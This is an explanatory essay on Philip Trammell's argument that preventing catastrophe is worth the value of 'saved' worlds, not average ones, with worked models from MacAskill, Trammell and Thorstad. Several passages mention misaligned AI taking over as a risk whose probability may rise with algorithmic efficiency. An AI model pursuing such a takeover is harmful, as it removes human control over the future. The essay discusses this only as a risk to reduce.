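# Philip Trammell's "Which World Gets Saved" and how conditioning on survival changes priorities

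## The 2018 post and the claim it makes

Arguments for preventing human extinction usually start from the size of the future. Civilisation could last a very long time and include a great many good lives, so even a small increase in its chance of survival looks enormously valuable. In *Which World Gets Saved*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell (2018) pointed out that an effort to prevent a catastrophe makes a difference only in worlds where the catastrophe would otherwise have happened, and these may differ from the average world. If their futures tend to be worse, preventing the catastrophe is worth less than the average future suggests, and in an extreme case it does harm.

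"World" here means one of the ways things might be, for all anyone knows. A surviving world is any world that avoids the catastrophe. A saved world survives only because somebody intervened, which makes the intervention "pivotal" in that world. People who argue for prevention tend to credit the intervention with the value of an average surviving world. Trammell claims they should consider the value of saved worlds instead.

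### The argument from the size of the future

The reasoning that Trammell set out to complicate uses expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of a hundred lives.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applied this to the whole of the future. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there will be at least 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of losing them all by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives in expectation. Trammell quotes this figure at the start of the post (Bostrom's wording is "a hundred times the value of a million human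 lives"). Bostrom considers it conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including those raises his estimate of the lives at stake to 10⁵².

Bostrom had earlier summed up the argument in a slogan. A utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing, can replace the instruction to maximise expected utility with a simpler one: "Minimize existential risk!" The 2013 version is more guarded. It tells people to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom calls this rule Maxipok and describes it as at best a rule of thumb.

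The calculation uses a single number for the value of the future. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, later used the same passage from Bostrom to start a series on how such estimates come out too high. Trammell asks whether the average value of the future is the right number to multiply by, without disputing how large that average is. If the worlds saved by that small reduction in risk hold only a tenth of the average value, the hundred million lives become ten million. That is still large enough that the discount does little to change Bostrom's comparison with ordinary charity. The discount matters much more when someone is choosing between two ways of helping the long-term future, and it matters most if the value of the saved worlds turns out to be negative.

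Trammell and Bostrom also define their terms differently, which affects how much of a correction the post makes. By "x-risk" Trammell means an event that would bring the value of future civilisation to roughly zero, such as extinction or a war that permanently sends humanity back to the Stone Age. Bostrom's category is wider and also covers a civilisation that reaches technological maturity in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". If a civilisation escapes nuclear war only to end up in that condition, it has still suffered an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, and a follower of Maxipok gains nothing by having saved it. On Trammell's definition it has survived, and the rescue is a complete success for someone whose goal is to "minimize existential risk".

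So the wide definition already covers part of Trammell's worry, but not all of it. Maxipok only distinguishes futures that are OK from those that are not, while Trammell also cares about the difference between a splendid future and a passable one, and between an empty future and a hellish one.

### Two objections that people were already making

Trammell mentions two replies that were in circulation by 2018. One is that the future may contain more pain than pleasure, and a utilitarian who finds that likely loses the reason to secure it. The other is that the same resources might do more good if spent on better institutions or faster economic growth than on immediate risk reduction. Such work might improve the course of the future while also making later catastrophes less likely. Beckstead (2013) had made a general version of the second reply in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste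 argument*. He argued that Bostrom's reasoning shows that humanity's long-term potential matters a great deal, but that many kinds of action can affect that potential, and the reasoning gives no special priority to reducing existential risk.

A reader of the post asked how these two objections differ, and Trammell answered in a December 2018 comment. Under the first objection, reducing the risk is actually bad. Under the second, reducing it is good, but the money could do more good if spent another way. Perhaps the resources that would cut the risk by 0.001% could instead improve the future by 0.002%, given survival.

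Trammell's own point needs neither premise. Someone can believe that the future is good in expectation, even hugely good, and still find that the future of a saved world is poor, because the belief covers all the ways things might go and the intervention makes a difference in only some of them. The point also doesn't depend on there being a better project to fund, since it lowers (or raises) the value of the prevention work itself. And while the first objection applies equally to every attempt to prevent extinction, Trammell's doesn't, because the value of a saved world depends on which catastrophe would have ended it. A person who accepts his point may give more priority to preventing one catastrophe and less to preventing another.

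### Peaceful and violent worlds

Trammell's example depends on an unknown fact about human psychology. Perhaps the psychologist Steven Pinker is right that violence has been in steady decline, and the decline will continue until violence disappears. Or perhaps some anger and impulsiveness will always remain, however favourable the surroundings, and will keep causing fights, mass torture and world wars. A reader objected that Pinker credits the decline to trade, norms and other social developments, with human nature staying much the same. Trammell replied that the example needs only a disagreement about whether violence can approach zero or can never fall below some floor, such as one world war per century.

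Suppose, as an extreme case, that the future is very good if the peaceful hypothesis is true and very bad if the violent one is. Suppose also that the peaceful hypothesis is more likely, so the future looks good overall and the first of the older objections fails. A world war that ends civilisation is much more probable in a violent world than in a peaceful one, so the worlds it would destroy are mostly violent. In that case, Trammell writes, the danger of war works as a kind of "fuse", "turning off the lights rather than letting the family burn". Preventing the war would mostly save worlds whose long future would be terrible.

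An asteroid, by contrast, is as likely to strike a peaceful world as a violent one, so the worlds that asteroid defence saves are a representative sample of all worlds. If the average future is good, saving them is good. On these assumptions, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons, would disproportionately save violent worlds. Someone who believes the average future is good might therefore support asteroid defence and oppose the Initiative.

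That conclusion is meant to be startling, and Trammell did not defend it strongly. A reader pointed out that much nuclear risk comes from accidents, which are poor evidence of a violent future. Trammell kept the principle, because any work against deliberate war is still more likely to save violent worlds, but agreed that the Initiative and asteroid deflection may differ little in practice. The example also assumes that violence now is good evidence of violence centuries from now, which may not be true.

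The post also contains a milder version in a single sentence, which I think is more useful to remember. Suppose both futures are good, but one is much better than the other. Then no one has reason to welcome a war or to oppose an organisation that prevents it. But if two risks are equally likely and equally easy to reduce, the one that threatens the better worlds deserves more of the effort. This version requires only a link between how exposed a world is to some danger and how well that world would do afterwards, not a belief that extinction could be a mercy.

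The asteroid case is also less representative than the example suggests. Bostrom judges the chance of extinction from natural causes within a century to be extremely small, and attributes the great bulk of existential risk to human activity. If he is right, the average future is plainly the correct measure for only a small part of the total risk. For most of the rest, someone has to work out whether the people and institutions that produce the danger would also make the future worse if humanity survived.

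### The bunker misreading

Readers can easily take the argument to be about damage. A civilisation that barely survives a pandemic may be too broken to flourish, so saving it at the last moment achieves less than one might hope. One reader asked whether the central case was a world that narrowly survives and then stalls in chaos.

Trammell's reply of 10 December 2018 discussed bunkers. Stocking bunkers with canned beans would "save the world" only after bombs had destroyed most of it, and nobody would expect such a world to go on to great things. He accepted this as an extreme instance of his point, but said that it was not the most general illustration. A more general one is an effort that stops the bombs from ever falling, which leaves the saved world undamaged. The effort was pivotal only if there would have been a nuclear disaster without it, and a world where that is true is probably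 more prone to nuclear annihilation than we would otherwise have thought, which he wrote "doesn't bode well for the future".

In the bunker case the war causes the bad future, whereas in the general case there is no war and the poor prospects come from whatever made war likely. Similarly, if a landlord fits sprinklers in a thousand buildings, the sprinklers will be useful mostly in buildings with bad wiring. Those buildings probably have other faults, even if the sprinklers put the fire out before it does any damage.

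Trammell writes that his point holds "even assuming that we will never find out" which worlds were saved. A donor deciding today knows that the gift will matter only if the disaster would otherwise happen, and can ask what the world is probably like in that case.

### Questions left open, and the reception

In the post, Trammell does not estimate how much worse saved worlds are or offer a method for finding out. He says he aims only to raise a consideration which, "though obvious once stated", had received too little attention. He lists some of the difficulties. One concerns efforts that reduce the danger indirectly, for instance by making people more cooperative in general. If such an effort averts a war, it does so because people have become more cooperative, which is itself a good sign about the world it saves. Trammell later gave the example of moral circle expansion, the attempt to widen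 the range of beings whose interests people take seriously. It would lower existential risk only by succeeding in other ways first, so it would disproportionately save good worlds.

Another difficulty concerns decision theory. Suppose you think that saving the world in some situation would do more harm than good, but that finding yourself working to save it would be evidence that the world is better than you had thought. Working to save it could then be the right choice under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act partly by what it indicates, but not under causal decision theory, which considers only the act's effects. Trammell called this a generic application of a familiar dispute and took no side.

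Commenters mostly liked the idea but disagreed about how much use to make of it. One guessed that broad considerations, such as people generally seeking what makes them happy, settle the value of the long-run future well enough that there is little need to ask which world is being saved. In the exchange that followed, both parties thought it plausible that a full analysis would vindicate Bostrom's simplification, but they disagreed about whether to rely on it before anyone had done that analysis. Lukas Gloor commented in January 2022 that he used the reasoning in many places but wasn't sure it would ever lead him to a useful conclusion.

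Trammell reports that the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord both said they had not thought of the idea and considered it a good point. A commenter recalled something "slightly similar" in the work of Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes. In Baum's case, as the commenter describes it, a violent civilisation destroys itself before it has the technology to wipe out whole species, which may be the better outcome if recovery is fairly quick. In both cases a disaster prevents something worse, but Baum's depends on civilisation getting another try, whereas Trammell's catastrophes are final.

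The idea did not immediately enter the field's formal research programme. Three months after the post, Trammell and three co-authors published *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019), which set out questions for academics who might work with that institute. It includes both of the older objections, as questions about whether the expected value of humanity's continued existence might be negative and whether changing the course of the future might be better than reducing particular large risks. Its main sections on longtermism and on general prioritisation do not include the question of how good the future would be given that an intervention had averted a catastrophe. Their closest question is about the chance that future decision-makers will be people to whom we would gladly defer. Trammell's version would concern that chance in the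 worlds that needed saving, where it might well be lower.

MacAskill later took up the point in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the essay that opens his series on improving the futures in which humanity survives. He argues that a world that had to be rescued from extinction is probably worse coordinated and worse steered than most, or more fragile over the long term, and in a footnote he credits the argument to Trammell's post. He and Trammell co-wrote the supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which replaces peaceful and violent psychologies with a well-run and a badly-run state of the world, both of positive value, and assigns numbers to each.

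## How to calculate the value of a saved world

To make Trammell's argument exact, start with a list of the states the world might be in, such as well run and badly run. Each state has a probability, a risk of catastrophe, and a value that its future would have if it escaped the catastrophe. Three different averages come out of such a list, and people easily mistake one for another:

- The *plain average* weights each state's future by the probability of that state and nothing else.
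- The *value given survival* weights the states as we would if we knew that the world had escaped the catastrophe. Safe states count for more, because more of the surviving worlds come from them.
- The *value of a saved world* weights the states as we would if we knew that the intervention had been pivotal. A state counts for more if the intervention stops more catastrophes there.

The last of these is what Trammell meant by the value of the future "conditional on the fact that we marginally averted" a risk. This value can move in the opposite direction from the value given survival. If dangerous states also have poor futures, learning that the world survived raises our estimate of its future's value, but learning that it survived only because of a rescue lowers that estimate.

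The relevant average depends on the kind of work. Efforts to prevent a catastrophe have value only in saved worlds, while efforts to improve the future have value in any surviving world. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, a LessWrong post about the second kind, therefore conditions on survival alone. It argues that if survival is very unlikely, the surviving worlds will be strange, perhaps ones where civilisation collapsed and lost most of its knowledge.

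### The general formula

A catastrophe leaves a future worth roughly zero. Preventing one therefore gains the whole value of the future that follows, and the expected gain from an intervention is:

gain = sum over all states of P(state) × rise in survival probability × value if it survives

Suppose a state has a probability of one half, the intervention raises its chance of survival from 60% to 62%, and its future would be worth 10 units. That state contributes 0.5 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.1 units.

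Dividing the total gain by the mean rise in survival probability gives the value per unit of survival probability gained. As long as the intervention never causes a catastrophe of its own, this is the value of a saved world. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, so:

value of a saved world = plain average + (covariance of value with the rise) ÷ (mean rise)

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high in the same states. It is negative if the intervention raises the chance of survival more in states with poor futures, as in Trammell's case of preventing war, and positive if it raises that chance more in states with good ones. If the increase is the same in every state, the covariance is zero and the plain average is correct.

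One commenter on the 2018 post compared this to mission hedging, which means choosing investments that pay best when money can do the most good. Trammell agreed that the connection made sense, since we want efforts to reduce risk to be more effective in the worlds where they are more valuable.

The formula holds the value of each state's future fixed, so it applies to interventions that change only the chance of reaching that future. It also treats a saved world as no worse than any other surviving world in the same state. Anyone using the formula would have to enter a lower value for worlds saved only by bunkers.

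### MacAskill and Trammell's model

In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), MacAskill and Trammell wanted to compare work that helps civilisation survive with work that makes surviving futures better. They reduced the problem to two numbers:

value of the future ≈ S × F

S (Surviving) is the probability of getting through this century without a near-total loss of value. F (Flourishing) is the expected value of the future given survival, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. F is assumed to be positive overall, so raising S does good.

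Using a product of only two terms is a simplification. Nearly all the value lies in the far future, so a civilisation that survives to 2100 and dies out soon afterwards counts for almost nothing. Strictly, the product should therefore include a third term for the chance of surviving later centuries. MacAskill and Trammell assume that present actions can't affect this chance and that it is the same for every option, so leaving it out doesn't change how the options rank. In the notes to the full text, reposted as MacAskill's *Supplement* (2026), they admit that this assumption isn't strictly true. They think a more realistic treatment would make rescues look worse, since a world that needed one probably faces more danger later too.

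The top of the scale, the "best feasible" future, is one at the 99.99th percentile of your own probability distribution over how good the future might be. A civilisation fails to survive, in this sense, if something has more or less guaranteed a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero on that scale. The definition doesn't require a value of exactly zero because nearly all disasters, including many takeovers by misaligned AI, would leave a future with some other value. A future full of suffering counts as survival and lowers F.

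If S is 80% and F is 10%, the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Raising S by one percentage point brings that to 8.1%, while raising F by one point brings it to 8.8%, a gain eight times as large. But this comparison assumes that the additional surviving worlds have the average F, and Trammell's argument implies that theirs may be different.

### The two-state example

To illustrate, MacAskill and Trammell suppose that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19%, or badly run, with F at 1%. The plain average of F is 10%. The risk of catastrophe is 2% in the well-run state and 38% in the badly run state, or 20% overall.

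Suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our intervention. Before we learned this, the chance of being in the well-run state and heading for a catastrophe was 0.5 × 2% = 1%. For the badly-run state it was 0.5 × 38% = 19%. So 19 of the 20 percentage points of risk come from the badly-run state, and the probability that we are in it rises from 50% to 95%. The expected value of F falls from 10% to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, so raising S by one point is worth about a fifth of what it seemed to be worth before.

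A note in MacAskill's repost adds that F must be measured against the same maximum throughout. Learning that we live in a badly run world might also lower our estimate of the best feasible future. If F were measured as a share of that smaller maximum, it could rise even though the future had become worse.

The essay's starting figure of 10% should be about 12%, a correction that follows from its own numbers although MacAskill and Trammell don't make it. They define F as the expected value *given survival*, but 10% is the average without conditioning on survival. Well-run worlds survive 98% of the time and badly run worlds 62% of the time, so about 61% of surviving worlds are well run, which puts F at about 12%. Multiplying the 80% chance of survival by 12% gives 9.6%, the true expected value of the future in this example, whereas multiplying it by 10% gives only 8%. Measured from 12%, the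 fall to 1.9% is slightly more than sixfold.

Well-run worlds can account for much of an intervention's value even when a saved world has a 95% chance of being badly run. An intervention that stops one catastrophe in twenty in both states raises survival by 0.1 percentage points in the well-run state and 1.9 points in the badly-run state, or one point on average. The well-run state contributes 0.5 × 0.1% × 19%, and the badly-run state contributes 0.5 × 1.9% × 1%. Both come to 0.0095% of the value of a best feasible future. Each state supplies half of the total gain because a saved world is 19 times as likely to be badly run, but a well-run world is worth 19 times as much. Other numbers would generally give an unequal split.

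The total gain is 0.019% of a best feasible future. Raising F by one point in both states would gain 0.8%, so the advantage of working on F grows from a factor of 8 to about 42. MacAskill and Trammell see no strong argument that S is lower in worlds where somebody has successfully raised F, which would justify a matching discount on work on F.

### Changing where the intervention works

The note with the Bayesian calculation contains an assumption that is easy to pass over. MacAskill and Trammell set the chance of a successful rescue in each state equal to the risk in that state, as if the intervention stopped every catastrophe. An intervention that stops the same *share* of catastrophes in both states gives the same 95%. But nothing guarantees that a real intervention works equally well in both, and different assumptions about this give very different answers, as these further calculations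 show:

| What the intervention does | Rise in survival, well-run state (points) | Rise in survival, badly-run state (points) | Saved worlds that are badly run | Value of a saved world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 5% of catastrophes in both states | 0.10 | 1.90 | 95% | 1.9% |
| Raises the odds of survival by 5% in both states | 0.09 | 1.14 | 92% | 2.4% |
| Removes one point of risk in both states | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 10% |
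| Removes a separate 1% danger, unrelated to how the world is run | 0.98 | 0.62 | 39% | 12% |
| Stops half the catastrophes in the well-run state and 1% in the other | 1.00 | 0.38 | 28% | 14% |

The second row uses an assumption from Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of success by the same amount whatever the starting probability. The resulting change in probability is largest near 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. The same effort therefore raises the probability more in badly-run worlds, which start at 62%, than in well-run worlds, which start at 98%, so the discount is nearly as severe as in the original example.

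When the intervention removes the same absolute risk from both states, the covariance disappears and a saved world is worth the plain average of 10%. The asteroid in Trammell's post is slightly different because a world that escapes it must still survive every other risk, and well-run worlds do so more often. Asteroid defence therefore has its full effect only in worlds that would survive those other risks, so the value given survival is the right measure for it.

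In the last row, the badly-run state is still 19 times as dangerous, yet a saved world is worth more than an average surviving one. This might happen if the intervention relied on competent institutions. So knowing that the more dangerous state has worse prospects isn't enough to show that saved worlds are poor; one also has to know in which state the intervention succeeds. This intervention raises survival by only 0.69 points on average, compared with one point for the intervention in the first row, but its total gain is about five times as large.

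Forethought's 2026 essay reaches a similar conclusion in words. Interventions that work best where the future is promising may be worth more than others with a larger average effect on survival, and the essay recommends acting as though you were optimistic about the factor you aren't working on. That advice has limits, because the good a project does also depends on how much it raises the chance of survival. If one project's saved worlds are worth 14% and another's are worth 1.9%, the second still does more good if it raises the chance of survival by more than about seven and a half times as much.

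### Imagining only the worlds where you succeed

In a comment on the 2018 post, Lukas Gloor wondered whether there was something "a bit fishy" about imagining only the worlds where one's contribution makes the difference. It does look like an odd way to plan, because most attempts to save the world will fail, and nobody will ever learn which ones succeeded.

The formula adds up the gain over every state, weighted by the probabilities a person assigns before acting, so no one has to know that they succeeded. Worlds that would have survived anyway, and worlds that perish despite the effort, drop out of the sum because the intervention doesn't change whether they survive. Talking about "the value of a saved world" is a way of rearranging this sum.

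Economists have long used this kind of reasoning. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) begins with an auction for an oil lease in which each bidder has a private estimate of what the oil is worth. A bidder who offers their full estimate will tend to win only when everyone else's estimate is lower, and will then pay too much. Bidders can avoid this by asking beforehand what would have to be true if their bid were the highest, and bidding less.

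They then apply the idea to elections. Suppose a reform is better than the status quo only if it is cheap, and uninformed voters think it is 90% likely to be expensive. At least one voter knows the truth. If all the uninformed voters choose the status quo, one of them can change the result only when somebody else has voted for the reform, which happens only if the reform is cheap. So an uninformed voter should vote for the reform, despite being 90% sure that it is the worse option, and can reason this way without finding out whether their ballot was decisive. If all the uninformed voters did so, the argument would no longer hold, and Feddersen and Pesendorfer conclude that in this example they do best to abstain and leave the decision to the informed voters.

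The economists can derive the chance of being pivotal from the rules of the auction or election, but for a project to prevent a catastrophe, someone has to estimate that chance for each possible state of the world. As the table shows, the answer is sensitive to those estimates.

Gloor's suspicion is also justified in one respect, because someone who thinks only about saved worlds will overlook what the project does to all the others. In the two-state example, 80% of worlds survive without help. Suppose a project raises S by one point in the way MacAskill and Trammell assume, but also lowers F by a tenth of a percentage point in both states, perhaps because it requires intrusive surveillance. The side effect lowers expected value by 0.08% of a best feasible future, about four times what the rescue adds.

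### Whether your own choice is evidence

Gloor linked his worry to Trammell's remarks about decision theory, but those remarks are about a separate question. When you condition on being pivotal, you consider what the world is like if the intervention makes the difference. Trammell's remarks are about whether choosing to intervene should itself change your view of which state you are in.

Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and influence with a coin of unknown bias. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next will too, but the first toss doesn't affect the second.

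Both theories allow the correction for saved worlds. In the philosopher David Lewis's version of causal decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you multiply the probability of each state by the utility of acting in that state, then add up the results. Subtracting the same sum for not acting gives the gain formula above. The states have the same probabilities in both sums because the choice doesn't cause the world to be well run or badly run.

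An evidential theorist lets those probabilities change with the act, so evidential and causal theorists can reach the opposite verdicts that Trammell described. Suppose that the badly-run future in the two-state example is worth minus 3% instead of 1%. A saved world is then worth minus 1.9% on average, and an intervention that raises S by one point does harm equal to 0.019% of a best feasible future, so a causal theorist would reject it.

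Suppose that people in well-run worlds are more inclined to take on such projects, so choosing to act is evidence that your world is well run. Allowing for the risk of catastrophe, a well-run world is better than a badly run one by about 20% of the value of a best feasible future. If acting raises your probability that the world is well run by a tenth of a percentage point compared with not acting, that evidence adds about 0.02% to the expected value, slightly more than the harm subtracts. Evidential decision theory therefore favors acting. This weak evidence is enough because it bears on the value of the whole future, whereas the intervention changes the outcome in only one world in a hundred.

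How much a choice indicates depends on what the person already knows. A donor who already knows their own motives, and how common they are, may learn almost nothing from deciding to give. In November 2018 a reader argued that our efforts against malicious actors should count as evidence that people will restrain such actors in the future. Much of that point doesn't depend on the dispute between the theories. Efforts other people have already made are ordinary evidence about the state of the world, and a causal theorist can use them to revise the probabilities before applying the formula. The theories disagree only about the evidence from the choice the donor still has to make.

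## Whether saved worlds are worse than average

In the two-state example, the badly run world is 19 times as dangerous as the well-run one, and its future is worth a nineteenth as much. MacAskill and Trammell picked these numbers to illustrate the arithmetic, so the numbers are not evidence that more dangerous worlds have worse prospects. People have proposed several reasons why they might, some much stronger than others.

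### Bad character and bad institutions

The simplest reason to think saved worlds are worse than average comes from MacAskill and Trammell: a world where somebody had to avert a catastrophe is probably "a shambles in other ways, too". In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) consider coordination essential for averting many extinction risks, so they expect a civilisation that lasts long enough to settle space to be well coordinated. This is a reason for optimism about surviving worlds in general, but if good coordination usually keeps worlds safe, a world that needed rescuing probably lacked it.

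A reader of the 2018 post objected that this assumes a fixed human nature. If behaviour depends heavily on circumstances, or varies a lot between people, one person's attempt to start a nuclear war is little evidence about people in general. If behaviour is stable for now but open to change, the attempt is evidence only of what people are like now. The reader thought this last possibility mattered most. Culture already affects traits as basic as susceptibility to optical illusions, mostly without anyone intending it, and the sciences of behaviour change are young. Researchers might find very good ways to temper violent inclinations within decades, and people could also change their own biology over centuries.

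The reader borrowed an analogy from a podcast, in which humanity is like a child we might trust with scissors but not with an assault rifle. Giving Trammell's argument too much weight would be like letting the child keep the rifle, on the grounds that an accident would only show that the child was always going to be reckless. That reasoning leaves out the possibility that a child who survives will grow up and become more careful.

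Trammell accepted this as a good argument against relying on his nuclear example. If human nature is so malleable, preventing a near-term nuclear war may not be such a bad sign for what follows. He kept the general point because the link between danger and later value could depend on beliefs about technological development or many other things. The reader doubted that these were separate from human nature. Physics limits what technology can do, but people decide whether to use it well and can reform their institutions.

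Malleability weakens the argument in proportion to how much of the present difference between the well-run and badly run worlds it erases. If only half of that difference lasts, their futures are worth 14.5% and 5.5% of the best feasible future, and a saved world is worth about 6%, compared with an average of 10%. If only a tenth lasts, a saved world is worth 9.2%, and the discount hardly matters.

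The objection relies on centuries of improvement, which may never come if something makes today's faults permanent before people outgrow them. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Jacy Reese Anthis, 2022) lists one way this could happen, "value lock-in", in which advanced AI or very long human lifespans fix the values of one period in place.

Accidents are poor evidence of a violent future, as another reader pointed out, but they are still evidence of carelessness. False alarms are more dangerous where governments keep many missiles ready to launch and check their warning systems carelessly, and carelessness is a bad trait in a civilisation that will later handle more powerful technology. An accidental war is therefore stronger evidence of a bad future than an asteroid, but weaker evidence than a deliberate war.

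How much we can learn about the world from a danger also depends on how many people it takes to produce it. One commenter, drawing on Pinker, argued that very few people want to cause as much harm as possible, and that we should worry more about companies and governments with bad incentives. If that is right, we learn almost nothing about the other eight billion people from stopping a lone terrorist, but a good deal about how the world is run from stopping a reckless arms race.

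### Dangers that recur

If a lone terrorist could have ended civilisation, then ending civilisation has become easy, and somebody else could try next century. Another commenter on the 2018 post similarly argued that if a defence against bioterrorism turns out to have been needed, people able and willing to attack are probably more common than we thought. A saved world might therefore have decent people and competent governments but still have a poor future, because it probably won't last long.

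Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, worked out how persistent risk affects the value of preventing extinction, and refined the argument in a later version, *High risk, low reward*. He starts with a simple model in which every century has the same value and the same extinction risk *r*, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected future is then worth (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries, which is four centuries at a risk of 20% per century and 999 at 0.1%.

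Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of survival rises by *f* × *r*. A world that gets through this century can expect 1/*r* centuries, counting the present one, so the gain is *f* × *r* × 1/*r* = *f* centuries. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When risk is higher, the same fractional cut is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the future it saves is shorter by the same factor. High estimates of risk therefore don't make prevention more valuable in this model, although people often cite them as a reason for urgency.

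Thorstad treats the level of risk as known. MacAskill and Trammell note that if someone doesn't know the level of risk, a successful rescue is evidence that it is high.

My own example, based on Thorstad's simple model, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the risk per century is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. If the world survives the present century, its expected total length, counting this century, is 100 centuries at the lower risk and 5 at the higher, for an average of 52.5. An intervention that cuts the risk by the same proportion in both worlds is 20 times as likely to prevent a catastrophe in the dangerous one. Therefore 20 of every 21 saved worlds are dangerous, and the expected length of a saved world is (100 + 20 × 5)/21, or about 9.5 centuries. Using the plain average of 52.5 instead would make the benefit look about five and a half times as large as it is, even though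 every century is equally good in both worlds.

Growth makes the discount larger. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the two futures are worth 10,000 and 25 times as much as the present century. Their plain average is about 5,000 times the present century's value, while a saved world is worth 500 times that value.

### Whether the danger will pass

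The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, new technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but the risk will become low if humanity survives the next few centuries. A saved world could then last a very long time.

Thorstad agrees that this could restore the great value of prevention, if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Let *N* be the number of dangerous centuries and *V* the expected number of centuries after they end. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* then gains

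*f*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*

centuries. The first part can never exceed one century, so the case for prevention rests on the second, which shrinks exponentially as *N* grows. With a risk of 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1%. It is worth only 1.6 if the risk drops to 1%, and 0.1 if the danger lasts fifty centuries. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% daily chance of dying this weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on safety, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

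Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall so far. Sagan and Ord hope humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Greater international unity, for example, would lead governments to consider the interests of all humanity. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity could make survival at most twenty times as important to them, which is much less than the argument needs. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord estimates the total natural existential risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all existential risk.

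The most developed reason comes from economics. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a larger share of their wealth on safety. Risk might therefore rise with technology at first and then fall, a pattern called an existential risk Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological development could lower the chance of a catastrophe ever happening, because civilisation would spend less time at each dangerous stage and reach the safer period sooner. They conclude in the abstract of a 2025 version, reposted on the blog Marginal Revolution (2025), that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

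Thorstad ranks an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner alone among the best arguments for a time of perils, but has two objections. That paper treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology. It also assumes that society divides its resources optimally, although every country would like others to pay for safety. The joint paper partly answers the first objection because it starts from dangerous technologies. The second still applies, since the curve in the joint paper also depends on good policy.

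That dependence matters a great deal for saved worlds, because bad policy may be the reason they needed saving. If the worlds with risks of 1% and 20% both become safe after this century and the next, with a risk of 0.1% per century from then on, they can expect 991 and 801 centuries. A saved world can then expect about 810, compared with a plain average of 896, so the discount is only about a tenth. But if the 20% world never becomes safe, the plain average is 498 centuries, and a saved world can expect only 52. A time of perils therefore keeps the discount small only if dangerous worlds also get out of it.

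It would be hard to be confident that dangerous worlds won't become safe. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to surviving for a billion years. Even a one-in-ten chance that the dangerous world becomes safe raises the expected future of a saved world from 52 centuries to about 128, though that is still less than a quarter of the new average of 538.

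Whether the danger recurs also matters. Nuclear weapons remain after each crisis, so a world that survives one crisis can still face another. A danger that arises only while people are first building a technology ends once they have built it safely. AI might pose this second kind of danger, and it might also help control other risks. Thorstad mentions the possibility that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single manager, but sets it aside as too large for his paper.

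### When danger and value rise together

MacAskill and Trammell also describe a case in which saved worlds would be better than average. Nobody knows how much capability the best possible algorithms could get from a given amount of computation. If they could get a great deal, AI systems may become dangerously capable very quickly, which would raise the risk that they take over. The same efficiency would let a later civilisation create more value with each unit of computation. So a world where somebody prevented an AI takeover is more likely to be one where very efficient algorithms are possible and the future could be more valuable.

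Suppose, for instance, that high-efficiency and low-efficiency worlds are equally likely. High-efficiency worlds have a 30% takeover risk and futures worth 12% on the same fixed scale, while low-efficiency worlds have a 10% risk and futures worth 8%. Cutting the risk by the same proportion in both saves three high-efficiency worlds for every low-efficiency one. The average saved world is then worth 11%, slightly more than the 10% average across all worlds.

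The efficiency of the best possible algorithm is a mathematical fact that moral progress can't change, so not every link comes back to psychology.

MacAskill and Trammell nevertheless think the argument from bad management is stronger, because it isn't clear how closely efficiency is tied to either the risk of takeover or the value a civilisation could create, though they acknowledge that this is debatable. Another reason for caution is that more attainable value helps only if the civilisation goes on to attain it. Both arguments could hold, since a world rescued from an AI takeover could be unusually badly run and have unusually great potential. The covariance in the general formula would include both effects.

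### How much the broad facts settle

The commenter who thought broad considerations settle the value of the long-run future would need little of this detail. Besides people's tendency to seek what makes them happy, the commenter pointed out that the physically possible amount of satisfaction may be enormous. The commenter also saw little reason to think pain is easier to produce than pleasure, and expected recreation and rewards to outweigh punishment and torture.

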